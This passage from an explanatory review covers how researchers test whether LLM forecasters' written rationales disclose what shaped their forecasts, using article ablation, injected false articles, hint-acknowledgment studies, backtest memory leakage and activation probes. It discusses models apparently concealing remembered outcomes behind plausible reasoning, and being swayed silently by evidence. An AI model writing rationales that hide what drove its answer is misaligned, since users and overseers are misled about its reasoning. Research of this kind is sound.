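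The experimenter again needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt to find the noise floor, which differs a great deal between systems. In Murphy's experiments, forecasts of one market question had an average standard deviation of 0.094 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.105 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both fell to about 0.03 when the agent kept a structured summary of its beliefs as it worked, but with GPT-5.4 the summary brought no reduction. (These runs also searched, so some of the variation came from the evidence.)

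If forecasts from single runs have a standard deviation of s, and the experimenter averages n runs with the article and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). For s = 0.10 and three runs of each, that is 0.08, so a shift of 0.05 could easily occur by chance.

Repeated runs capture only part of the noise, because deleting an article also shortens the prompt and renumbers the remaining articles, and models can react to these changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence, so the first figure is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender. In another experiment, they tested four kinds of edit on three medical decisions with two models. Of the 24 combinations, 14 had effects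 larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

Larger paraphrases also changed more answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on whether the patient should see a doctor 5% of the time when the paraphrase altered 5% of the words, and 13% of the time when it altered 60%. A fair control for ablation therefore has to change about as much text as the deletion does. It could replace the article with an equally long one on an unrelated subject, or reword the original. Yang and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, in which case the control is too strict and the test may miss real effects.

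They also recommend measuring shifts in probability instead of counting changed answers. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 but rarely changed the model's answer. For forecasts, the equivalent measure is again the signed change in log-odds.

### Removing articles from the Eternis prompts

Sarfati and colleagues ran the main ablation experiment on a forecasting model, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B and 354 questions. They removed one article at a time from each question's prompt, ran the original and each shortened prompt three times, and averaged the stated probabilities for each prompt. They then took the absolute difference between the original prompt's average and each shortened prompt's average. This gave 1,303 question-article pairs, or about 3.7 per question.

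To measure how similar two traces were, they averaged a score based on shared words and one based on matching sequences of characters. They compared three traces from the original prompt with each other to get a baseline for how similar traces are when nothing has changed. An article's score was this baseline minus the similarity between original and ablated traces, so a positive score meant that removing the article had changed the text by more than chance.

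Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the text (rank correlation 0.215). The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs, and in 107 of those (23%) the trace showed no change. Sarfati and colleagues call these cases "stealth influence".

Random error in either measure lowers a correlation. If half the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of about 0.43 would be measured as 0.215. That would still be a loose connection, but it would not suggest that the text barely responds to the evidence. The 23% figure depends on how well the researchers could detect a change in the text and on whether the forecasts really moved.

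#### Did the text really stay the same?

Word overlap is the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. "The clearance raises the probability considerably" and "The clearance barely raises the probability" share four of their six different words and score 0.67, although they disagree. "Approval from the regulator makes completion much likelier" agrees with the first sentence but scores 0.08 against it.

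Small but important changes also have little effect on the similarity score of a long text. Suppose a trace uses 400 different words, and the only sentence about the lawsuit contains 12 that occur nowhere else. Deleting that sentence leaves an overlap of 97%, and two ordinary runs of one prompt will usually differ by much more, so the trace could lose its only mention of the article and still count as unchanged. The 23% rate of silent influence is based on this score. Sarfati and colleagues also recorded whether each trace cited the removed article by name or title, which would be a better basis for the rate.

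The cutoff of zero creates another uncertainty. If removing an article had no effect on the text, chance would put about half the scores above zero and half below. The 107 pairs without a visible change could therefore mean that the text was unaffected in as many as 214. But in some of the 107, the text may have changed slightly and chance hid the change.

#### Did the forecast really move?

Three runs may be too few to reliably detect a shift of 0.05. The table shows how often two three-run averages for the same prompt would differ by more than 0.05, for several assumed standard deviations of a single run.

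| Standard deviation of a single run | Differences above 0.05, three runs each | Expected among 1,303 pairs | Differences above 0.05, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% | 54 | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 288 | 3% |
| 0.066 | 35% | about 460 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 54% | 704 | 26% |

The experiment found 460 such pairs. If the typical standard deviation had been 0.10, chance alone would have produced far more, so it must have been below that. But with a standard deviation of 0.066 on every question, chance would have produced all 460 even if no article had any influence. The real standard deviation could well be lower than 0.066, and it surely varies between questions.

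This matters for the 23% because a chance shift in the number often comes with no unusual change in the text, and the method then counts the shift as silent influence. If this happens with half of the chance shifts, 214 of them would produce all 107 silent cases. A standard deviation somewhat below 0.05 would produce that many chance shifts.

Sarfati and colleagues list among their expectations that the shifts should be distinguishable from ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt, but they give no result for this. They correct the text score for noise but not the forecast. The three original runs per question would allow at least a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A cleaner check would be a sham ablation, in which the experimenter runs the original prompt another three times, treats these runs as if an article were missing, and counts the "silent" cases. Only silent cases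 in excess of that count in the real ablation would be evidence of silent influence.

#### Were the two probabilities about the same thing?

In these questions, the model names an answer and states its confidence in that answer. If removing an article makes it switch to a rival candidate with equal confidence, the measured change is zero. In other pairs, a difference of 0.1 might compare the model's confidence in two different people.

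Sarfati and colleagues don't describe checking whether the model's answer changed. Such changes can't have been rare, since its answers often differed even between runs of the same prompt. The three probabilities in an average may also be for different names. An experimenter could count a change of answer as a change of forecast and compare probabilities only where the answer stays the same, or could avoid the problem by asking yes/no questions.

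Given these three difficulties, the 23% is a reason to suspect that evidence affects this model's forecasts without being reported in its rationales, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens. A later section discusses readings of the model's internal state on the same cases, which provide partly independent evidence.

### When two articles carry the same fact

Removing articles one at a time also gives misleading results when they overlap. Suppose two newspapers report the regulator's clearance, and the model correctly treats them as one piece of evidence. The forecast is 27% with both reports. Removing either one alone leaves it at 27%, but removing both lowers it to 11%. Single removals would suggest that neither report matters, although together they add 1.10 to the log-odds.

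A less careful model might count the clearance twice and forecast 53%. Removing one report would then lower the forecast to 27%, but the clearance would still appear in the trace. This would be classified as silent influence, which would be correct unless the rationale mentioned that the model had counted both reports. Repetition is a plausible cause of some of the 107 cases, since articles about the same event tend to repeat each other and a trace needs to state a fact only once.

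Articles can also depend on each other. If one reports that the regulator will approve the merger once the company sells its ports business, and another reports the sale, neither changes the forecast much alone. Removing either one eliminates nearly all of their combined effect, so the effects measured by removing each separately add up to almost twice the true total.

With only a few articles, the experimenter can test every combination. Five articles give 32 combinations, or 320 runs per question at ten runs each. An article's contribution is then its Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the articles could be added to the prompt. The two clearance reports would get 0.55 each. Grouping the articles by the fact they report and removing a whole group at once takes fewer runs. Sarfati and colleagues also ran each question with no articles at all. A large effect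 from removing all the articles, alongside small effects from removing single ones, would be a sign that the articles overlap.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) takes another approach. It removes evidence over several rounds and tracks the fact-checking model's verdict after each. If the verdict stays the same after the first round, the model may have cited the wrong evidence or relied little on what it cited. If it stays the same with all the evidence removed, the model probably drew on what it learned in training. To test a forecaster this way, the experimenter would remove the articles the rationale cites, run the model again, remove the articles the new rationale cites, and so on. If a merger forecast was still 27% with no articles left, something other than the articles would have to explain it. The next section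 considers one possible explanation, memory.

Some systems make each source's contribution explicit. In *LEAP* (2026), a model reads each item of evidence separately and reports how strongly it bears on the question, so anyone can delete an item and recompute the forecast. *LEAP* argues that an ordinary written rationale doesn't let a user isolate the influence of any one item. Any design that scores sources separately needs a rule for duplicates, or each copy will count in full. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026), the model merges or drops factors that share a cause before a formula multiplies the odds. Without that step, the Brier score on a small test set of 37 events worsened from 0.076 to 0.082.

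Even an explicit list of factors can leave out evidence the model saw. Cao and colleagues examined forecasts of share prices for 22 April 2026, when news about a ceasefire with Iran was a dominant influence on the market. The system's search summaries often mentioned the news, but only about half of the reports listed it as a factor. The formula multiplies only listed factors, so forecasts that omitted the news probably failed to account for it rather than using it without reporting it. The news could still have affected how the model weighted the factors it did list.

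### Adding a fabricated article

Injecting an invented fact avoids some of these problems, because the experimenter knows no other source contains it. Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the prompt. For each question, Claude Sonnet also judged whether each of three traces cited the article, and whether the trace accepted, weighed or rejected it.

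On 81.2% of questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. On 2.5%, or 12 questions, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it. On the remaining questions, about eight, it neither used nor mentioned the article. The model was easy to mislead because it treated any plausible article as strong evidence, but readers could usually notice this from its traces.

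A question counted as cited if any of its three traces mentioned the article. This favours the model, because a reader normally sees only one trace. Of the 1,227 traces for the 409 questions on which the model was misled, 46 (3.8%) didn't mention the article. The 12 questions with no citing trace account for 36 of these, and the other 10 were spread over the remaining 397 questions. The omissions were therefore concentrated in a few questions rather than randomly distributed. Reading those 12 individually might show what they have in common.

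In the injection test, 2.9% of the questions where the model was misled were silent, compared with 23% of the high-impact question-article pairs in the ablation test. Because the tests count different units and measure silence differently, these rates don't show that models omit real evidence eight times as often as false evidence. In the injection test, a judge checked whether the trace mentioned one particular article, while the ablation test used a similarity score to detect any unusual change in wording. A trace that cites an article in passing would pass the first test but could fail the second.

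A misleading article also tends to push the model towards a new answer, whereas a real one may only raise its confidence in its existing answer, for example from 0.5 to 0.6. It is hard to explain why someone else will become prime minister without mentioning the article behind the change, but a rationale can leave a small rise in confidence unexplained. To make the tests comparable, an experimenter could inject articles that support the model's existing answer, then remove them, and use the same judge both times.

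### Swapping whole sets of articles

A rationale can cite every article accurately and still mislead if the search returned evidence for only one side. Tao and colleagues compared search services on the same questions and found that four in five URLs came from only one service. Removing articles one at a time may miss the effect of a one-sided search, because no single article causes it.

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) changes the whole selection of documents a model reads. In one run, the model reads five documents that lean one way on remote work. In a separate run, it reads five that lean the other way, matched for strength of opinion and tone. In each run it then makes six decisions, such as whether a company should require office attendance, on a scale from 0 (office) to 2 (remote). The difference between the two runs'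 average scores measures how much the selection changes the model's decisions.

The audit uses the effects of five documents to predict how a model will respond to much longer contexts. Usman tested this with 45 different documents on three model families he had held out from development, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The five-document effects had a rank correlation of 0.855 with the effects of the longer sets. Using them as the prediction gave an average error of 0.167, compared with 0.436 for predicting no effect. The audit flagged nine combinations as susceptible, all correctly, but missed four of the 13 that were susceptible, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a flag.

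A separate experiment ruled out document order as the cause. Llama 3.2-3B shifted by 0.68 on the scale when the selection leaned the other way, but by only 0.06, within chance, when the same documents appeared in a different order. Gemma 4 chose the middle option in all 300 trials. A warning that the selection might be one-sided didn't reliably reduce the effect. The documents were synthetic and covered one topic. In a test of three current OpenAI agents, none of the 45-document effects was individually significant after correction for multiple tests. How well short audits work for forecasters is still unknown.

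The audit measures how much the evidence influences the forecast, which a forecaster should allow if the evidence is relevant. It doesn't measure whether the rationale discloses that influence. Researchers could easily check this by giving the merger forecaster five articles that favour the deal, then five that oppose it, and looking in each rationale for a statement that all the sources pointed the same way. If the forecast rises to 60% in one case and falls to 10% in the other, but both rationales read like balanced surveys, readers won't learn the most important fact about the forecast, which is that it depended on a one-sided set of articles.

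### Planted cues and market prices

Before the forecasting experiments, Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), both cited by Yang and colleagues, put hints into prompts and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. More recently, *Lie to Me* (2026) counted how often reasoning models acknowledged five kinds of hint, scoring the traces once with Claude Sonnet as the judge and once with a separate automated pipeline.

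| Kind of hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first two kinds rely on social pressure, and the last two invite the model to break a rule. By Claude Sonnet's count, models acknowledged social pressure least often, and GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged consistency hints only 16.7% of the time. But by the pipeline's count, models acknowledged sycophancy hints (which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people) most often, at a rate 43 points higher than by Claude Sonnet's. The choice between two reasonable ways of deciding whether a text "mentions" something can evidently reverse a conclusion. The injection experiment relied on a single judge, so its 2.5% may also depend on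 how mentions were counted.

Even Claude Sonnet's highest rate is well below that of the Eternis model, which cited the false article on 97% of the questions where it was misled. This may be because the forecasting prompt presents articles as material to use, so citing them is part of the task, whereas a model arguably shouldn't use a hint about the answer to an exam question at all and so has less reason to mention it.

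For forecasters, the obvious cue is a market price or a crowd forecast, and many systems are already given one. According to Murphy, the leading systems on ForecastBench in April 2026, including Cassi AI's, included the crowd estimate in the prompt for questions taken from prediction markets. His own system does the same, which substantially improved its forecasts on those questions. Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena includes market prices in the prompt alongside the news.

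The effect of showing a model an outside estimate varies. When Tao and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash see the market's quotes, its disagreement with the market fell by about half. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that forecasts were better calibrated when models treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), adding the human crowd's forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that "expert" figures in the prompt pulled GPT-4's estimates towards them, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the figures prevented this.

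These studies measured how the number affected the forecasts, but there seems to be no published test of whether forecasting rationales report its influence. A simple test would be to keep the merger articles fixed and change only the betting price, from 27% in one set of runs to 60% in another, a move of 1.40 in log-odds. If the average forecast rises from 27% to 42%, it has moved by 0.67, so the price has a weight of nearly one half in the forecast. The experimenter then counts how many of the traces mention the price, and how many of those present it as a main reason rather than a passing comparison.

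Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One adds a percentage unrelated to the merger, such as a company's market share, to test whether any number in the prompt shifts the forecast. The other removes the line that gives the price but leaves the price in a news article, where real systems may also find it. A model may cite the price in its rationale when the prompt labels it as a crowd forecast, but not when the same figure appears well into an article.

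## Remembered outcomes that the rationale leaves out

Deleting every article from the merger prompt does not remove what the model learned in training, which may still influence the forecast.

The risk is greatest in a backtest, where a forecaster answers questions about past events as if it were still some earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers use backtests because they give a score at once, while the proper test, asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes, can take months or years. But in a backtest the model may have already read how events turned out. If it remembers that the merger collapsed, it can give a 5% chance of completion and write a rationale about base rates, the clearance and the lawsuit without mentioning what it remembers.

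### Telling a model to forget

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether an instruction can prevent this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). They gave nine models 477 settled yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), so every model could have seen the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after all the cutoffs. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without written reasoning.

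If the instruction worked, the models should score about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models remember them better.

Reasoning in writing before answering didn't narrow the gap that remained once the instruction was in place. For the three models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, the gap was 0.086 when they answered directly and 0.097 when they reasoned first. For the other six models, it was 0.064 and 0.067.

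Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the traces on the older questions. The reasoning-trained models, which kept the largest advantage, scored higher on both logic and freedom from later knowledge. GPT-4o rated 99.4% of their traces logical and 98.8% free of later knowledge, compared with 96.7% and 98.2% for the other models.

### What an audit of the text can find

Some leaks are obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, and answered 100%. Others are harder to identify. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a rough anchor of 10 to 20% but answered 4%. The lower number may come from training data showing that the war went on, or just from an assessment that this war was harder to stop than most.

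The NATO rationale fails an audit for later knowledge and the ceasefire rationale passes, although the NATO rationale is probably more faithful because it states the knowledge behind the forecast. These audits measure whether a rationale complies with the instruction, not whether it is faithful.

A leak may also take up only one sentence. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) includes a trace, written as if in April, about whether Tesla would reveal its Robotaxi by August 2024. The first three points are based on what people knew in April, but the fourth begins "Historically, the event was ultimately". The audit labels each segment of a trace separately to catch such leaks.

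*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) also weighs each leak by its effect. The method splits a rationale into single claims and searches for the date each became public. It then reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's Shapley value, the same average that the previous section used for articles. This gives the share of the claims' total influence that comes from later knowledge. With only a date instruction, three models had shares of 1.0 to 5.2% on questions that resolved before their cutoffs, and 0.2 to 0.6% on questions that resolved afterwards.

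This audit can't detect a remembered outcome that the rationale doesn't mention. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the score with all the claims visible and the score with none. If the model remembers that the merger collapsed and answers 5% with or without the claims, no claim gets any weight and the audit finds nothing wrong.

### Does the remaining advantage come from memory?

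Li and colleagues conclude that remembered outcomes influenced the forecasts without appearing in the traces. The models did better on questions they could have seen, and the traces don't explain why.

Open leaks are too rare to explain the gap of 0.097. If 1.2% of traces leaked and each leak turned a forecast with a typical Brier score of 0.24 into a perfect one, the average score would improve by 0.003. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human annotations on only 36 traces, too few to confirm such a low rate, but even a rate of 6% would improve the average by only about 0.014.

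It is harder to show that the rest comes from memory, because the later questions may have been more difficult. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the later ones, using forecasts from each question's first two weeks. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models. The 0.13 seems to be the gap without the instruction, but the models' gaps with the instruction were still several times the human one.

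However, the humans could use current news, while the models had to forecast as if it were January 2023. The older questions resolved within about 16 months of that date, and the later ones at least two years after it. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the later questions, and the drop would look like a sign that remembered outcomes had leaked into its forecasts on the older ones.

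Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored better than GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024 (0.136 against 0.204). On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions therefore can't be explained by better forecasting overall.

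Li and colleagues say that the cutoff is the only variable in this comparison, but the models come from different companies and were trained on different data. DeepSeek's training data may have covered the subjects that came up that quarter more thoroughly. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so some of the questions may have resolved after the cutoff.

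More importantly, DeepSeek's training data could have included news from October and November 2024 but not the outcomes. Knowing how ceasefire talks stood in November helps answer a question about December. Using that knowledge breaks the instruction, but it is different from recalling the outcome.

Recent background knowledge alone can produce a sizeable gap between a model's scores on older and newer questions. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' training cutoffs. Four did better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't distinguish memory from legitimate knowledge. If a model averages 0.11 on questions it may have seen, its score without remembered outcomes could be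 anything from 0.11 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range.

A sudden drop in performance at a model's cutoff is better evidence that it remembers outcomes, because background knowledge should go stale gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. Li and colleagues report that scores worsened at the models' cutoffs by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek, but quarterly averages are too coarse to separate a sudden drop from a steep decline.

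Zhang and Stadie found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, using archived live forecasts from related models as a baseline. A comparison with models from other companies didn't detect this drop, or any drop for three other leading models, but it could have missed effects below 0.05 to 0.11. Memory of outcomes probably explains part of the gap that Li and colleagues found, but nobody knows how much.

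### Which rationales are affected?

Even if memory caused the whole gap, the gap wouldn't show which rationales were unfaithful. Zhang and Stadie model memory as pulling an honest forecast h part of the way towards the outcome y:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wy.

Here w is how far the remembered outcome pulls the forecast toward what happened, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (perfect recall). This lowers the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w), so moving the forecast halfway to the outcome reduces the score by three-quarters.

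Suppose forecasts made without any memory of the outcomes would have an average Brier score of 0.24. If memory made 40% of the forecasts perfect and left the rest unchanged, the average would fall by about 0.097, and most of the rationales would omit nothing. The average would fall by about the same amount if memory moved every forecast 23% of the way to the outcome, but then every rationale that didn't mention the memory would be incomplete. For a merger that failed, this would change a forecast of 27% to 21%, and the usual rationale would fit either number.

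A single question can reveal that a model used its memory of later events if the correct answer as of the cutoff date differs from what happened. For example, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes a question about when Tokyo will hold the Olympics, to be answered using only knowledge up to 2018. The correct answer is 2020, so a model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the postponement. Cutoff instructions worked about 82.5% of the time when a question was directly about something that later changed, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly, as the pandemic did here.

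On the indirect questions, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 succeeded 48 to 72% of the time, compared with 13 to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning-trained models. Prompting an ordinary model to reason can have a different effect from training it to reason. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on such questions from 50.5% to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts. Having it first restate its cutoff raised success to 64.6%.

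Few forecasting questions have an honest answer as definite as 2020, so a more general method is to plant outcomes in a model's memory through training. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on documents about 988 past questions. The two sets of documents were the same, except that the researchers removed the outcomes from one set. With one document per question, the copy trained on the outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 better than the other copy's. With 64 documents per question, the difference was 0.063. Where they planted no outcomes, the copies scored about the same.

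Zhang and Stadie read the forecasts from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so neither copy wrote a rationale. Repeating the experiment with rationales would be useful. If the copies' forecasts for a question differed by more than the noise floor, and the informed copy's rationale didn't mention the outcome, that would be good evidence that that rationale was unfaithful.

### Concealment, or influence the model can't report?

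Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to hide what they remember. It rewards both correct answers and text that follows instructions, so a model that remembers an outcome does best by writing an argument that leads to it without revealing the memory. The larger gap for reasoning-trained models fits this account. But the study compared three such models with six others that differ in many ways, and didn't follow any model through training.

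The model may instead be unable to report the influence. Reading later news could lead it to associate a company with failure without leaving it able to recall any fact about the merger. It would then judge the lawsuit more serious than it otherwise would, and report that judgment sincerely. Even a model that can recall the outcome isn't necessarily being deceptive by omitting it, since the prompt prohibited using later knowledge. The forecasts and traces could look the same in all these cases, so they aren't enough to tell which one occurred.

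The training method in Zhang and Stadie's *TEMPO* (2026) could make remembered outcomes even harder to separate from reasoned forecasts. It samples several answers to each question and rewards accuracy only if none of them cites a fact from after the forecast date. This reduced the share of claims citing such facts from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The two trained models then ranked stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019 and scored 0.625 and 0.630, where 0.5 is chance. Before this training, the same models had scored 0.476 and 0.497 on a different set of questions from after their knowledge cutoffs.

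*TEMPO* treats this advantage as genuine prediction, but Li and colleagues attribute the same pattern of clean text and good scores to memory. Memory seems the more likely explanation here, because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic in December 2019. Zhang and colleagues had themselves argued that a model is probably using later knowledge if it ranks these shares well. The reward is also the same for skill and for memory that stays out of the text, so the training may strengthen both.

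### Running a backtest that memory can't spoil

Questions that resolve after training ends are the safest. Stated cutoffs are approximate, so Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months. The model's release date is a firm limit if neither its weights nor its system prompt has changed since. *HindsightBench* (2026) uses a model's behaviour to estimate when its knowledge actually ends, which costs $19 to $30 for a mid-range commercial model. Models trained only on text up to a given year, such as those in *DatedGPT* (2026), can't remember later outcomes, but testing them doesn't reveal what another model remembers.

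A date-filtered search can still reveal outcomes. When Zhang, Chen and Stadie gave models such a search tool, later facts accounted for 16.7 to 18.5% of the claims' influence, even on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Those facts must have come from the search results.

If a test has to use older questions, the tester should check recall in a separate run where the model is free to use its memory. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) did this in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* with 1,300 prediction markets that closed between January 2023 and January 2025. They asked the model to say whether it recognized the event, state the outcome, and give at least two supporting facts. A wrong outcome scored 0, a right outcome with clear factual errors scored 0.5, and a right outcome with sound evidence scored 1. The supporting facts matter because a model can guess a yes/no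 outcome correctly without remembering it.

Four recent models named an outcome for 888 to 957 of the markets, with average grades of about 0.9. A tester could drop the questions whose outcomes a model remembers, or check whether the model has an advantage only on those questions. Bhaskara and colleagues studied whether recall predicts forecasting skill, and did not test whether rationales leave out remembered outcomes.

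A model that can't name an outcome may still be weakly influenced by it and shift its forecast towards it. A fact from after the forecast date in the trace proves that the backtest has a leak, but a model can also use a remembered outcome without mentioning any such fact.

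## Reading the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its computation directly and may find signs of an influence that never appears in the text, such as a remembered outcome.

### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A token's activations carry information from the text before it. The activations at the end of the merger prompt may therefore reflect the base rate, both articles and the answer the model is likely to give, even before it writes anything. People can't interpret the raw numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that extracts one kind of information from them.

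Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the 36-layer Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The model answered each OpenForesight training question once, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers then froze the forecaster so that training the probes could not change it. They ran each prompt and trace through it and collected one layer's activations for every token up to a chosen point.

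Traces differ in length, so the probe first has to pool the activations into a summary of fixed size. The simplest way is to average them. If x₁ to x_N are the activations of N tokens, the summary m and the probe's output p are

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·m + b)).

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. It penalizes the probe for giving a high p to a wrong forecast or a low p to a right one, so p becomes an estimate of the probability that the forecast is correct. Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns how much weight to give each token. Covariance pooling records which activation patterns tend to occur together across the text, which an average can miss. The researchers tried all three methods at every layer and at seven points between the end of the prompt and the end of the trace.

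### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total, a_b is the share that were right and c_b is the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 forecasts at 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.4, of which 40 are right. The first bin is off by 0.2 and the second by nothing, so the error is 0.1.

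As with the forecaster that always gives the long-run average, good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right forecasts from wrong ones. Discrimination measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct forecast has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the forecasts rank by confidence, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

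### The probe's calibration

The best probe for Eternis-Forecaster 8B used covariance pooling at layer 21 over nearly the whole trace. Sarfati and colleagues tested it on 3,020 runs. They also trained probes on two GLM models that had no special training for these forecasts.

| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence | Discrimination, probe | Discrimination, stated confidence |
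|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The Eternis model's stated confidence was roughly accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The probe stayed close to the true rates throughout. It also did better than the stated confidence on questions from other news sources, though by a smaller margin. On Al Jazeera questions, its error was 0.140, against 0.178 for the stated confidence.

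This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on tens of thousands of outcomes to estimate how often such forecasts come true, while the stated confidence had no such correction. In the Eternis model, the two are equally good at separating forecasts that come true from those that don't, so they differ mostly in scale. A simple conversion of the stated confidence, fitted to the same training questions, could turn 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44 without using the model's internal state.

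The researchers report that comparison for competition mathematics but not for forecasts. They used a Qwen model that they had trained to state its confidence accurately. Its stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe discriminated better than any alternative. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly found that, after Platt scaling, confidence measures based on a model's output generally had lower calibration errors than probes, but a linear probe still had the best Brier score.

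Probes may have more of an advantage over stated confidence on unfamiliar kinds of questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-14B on factual questions. On the kind of questions used for fitting, rescaling the stated confidence worked as well as a probe, with an error of 0.013 compared with the probe's 0.015. On three other sets of questions, the rescaled confidence had an average error of 0.274, while the probe's errors ranged from 0.014 to 0.078. A probe might therefore help when a forecasting system moves from elections to epidemics, but this would have to be tested on forecasts.

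None of this shows that the model's words were unfaithful. The merger forecaster described earlier counted the clearance twice and reached 53%, and its trace showed how. A probe might learn that forecasts based on repeated articles tend to be overconfident, and give a lower figure. The probe would be better calibrated than the model, but the trace would still accurately describe how the model reached 53%.

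### What the probe has learned

The paper's title says that forecasters know things they don't say. The result for GLM-4.5-Air supports this better than the Eternis result does. The GLM-4.5-Air probe kept a discrimination advantage of 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) after the researchers removed runs whose traces stated a probability early. So the activations contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't reflect. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding advantage was 0.055 and could be due to chance.

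Much of this information seems to concern how hard the question is. Probes on the Eternis model reached a discrimination of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. All runs of a question share the same prompt, so a probe at that point can separate easy questions from hard ones but can't distinguish good runs of the same question from bad ones. This fits the finding that the larger Eternis model's forced answers often match its final ones. However, a probe could detect that a question is easy even if the model's answer wasn't yet settled.

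Xi and colleagues tested this distinction on their factual questions. Among answers to the same question, the probe's discrimination was about 0.65, well below its overall figure. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than choosing the most common answer. A high probe score for a merger forecast might therefore mean only that mergers with similar news coverage are easy to forecast.

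### Using a probe to find silent influence

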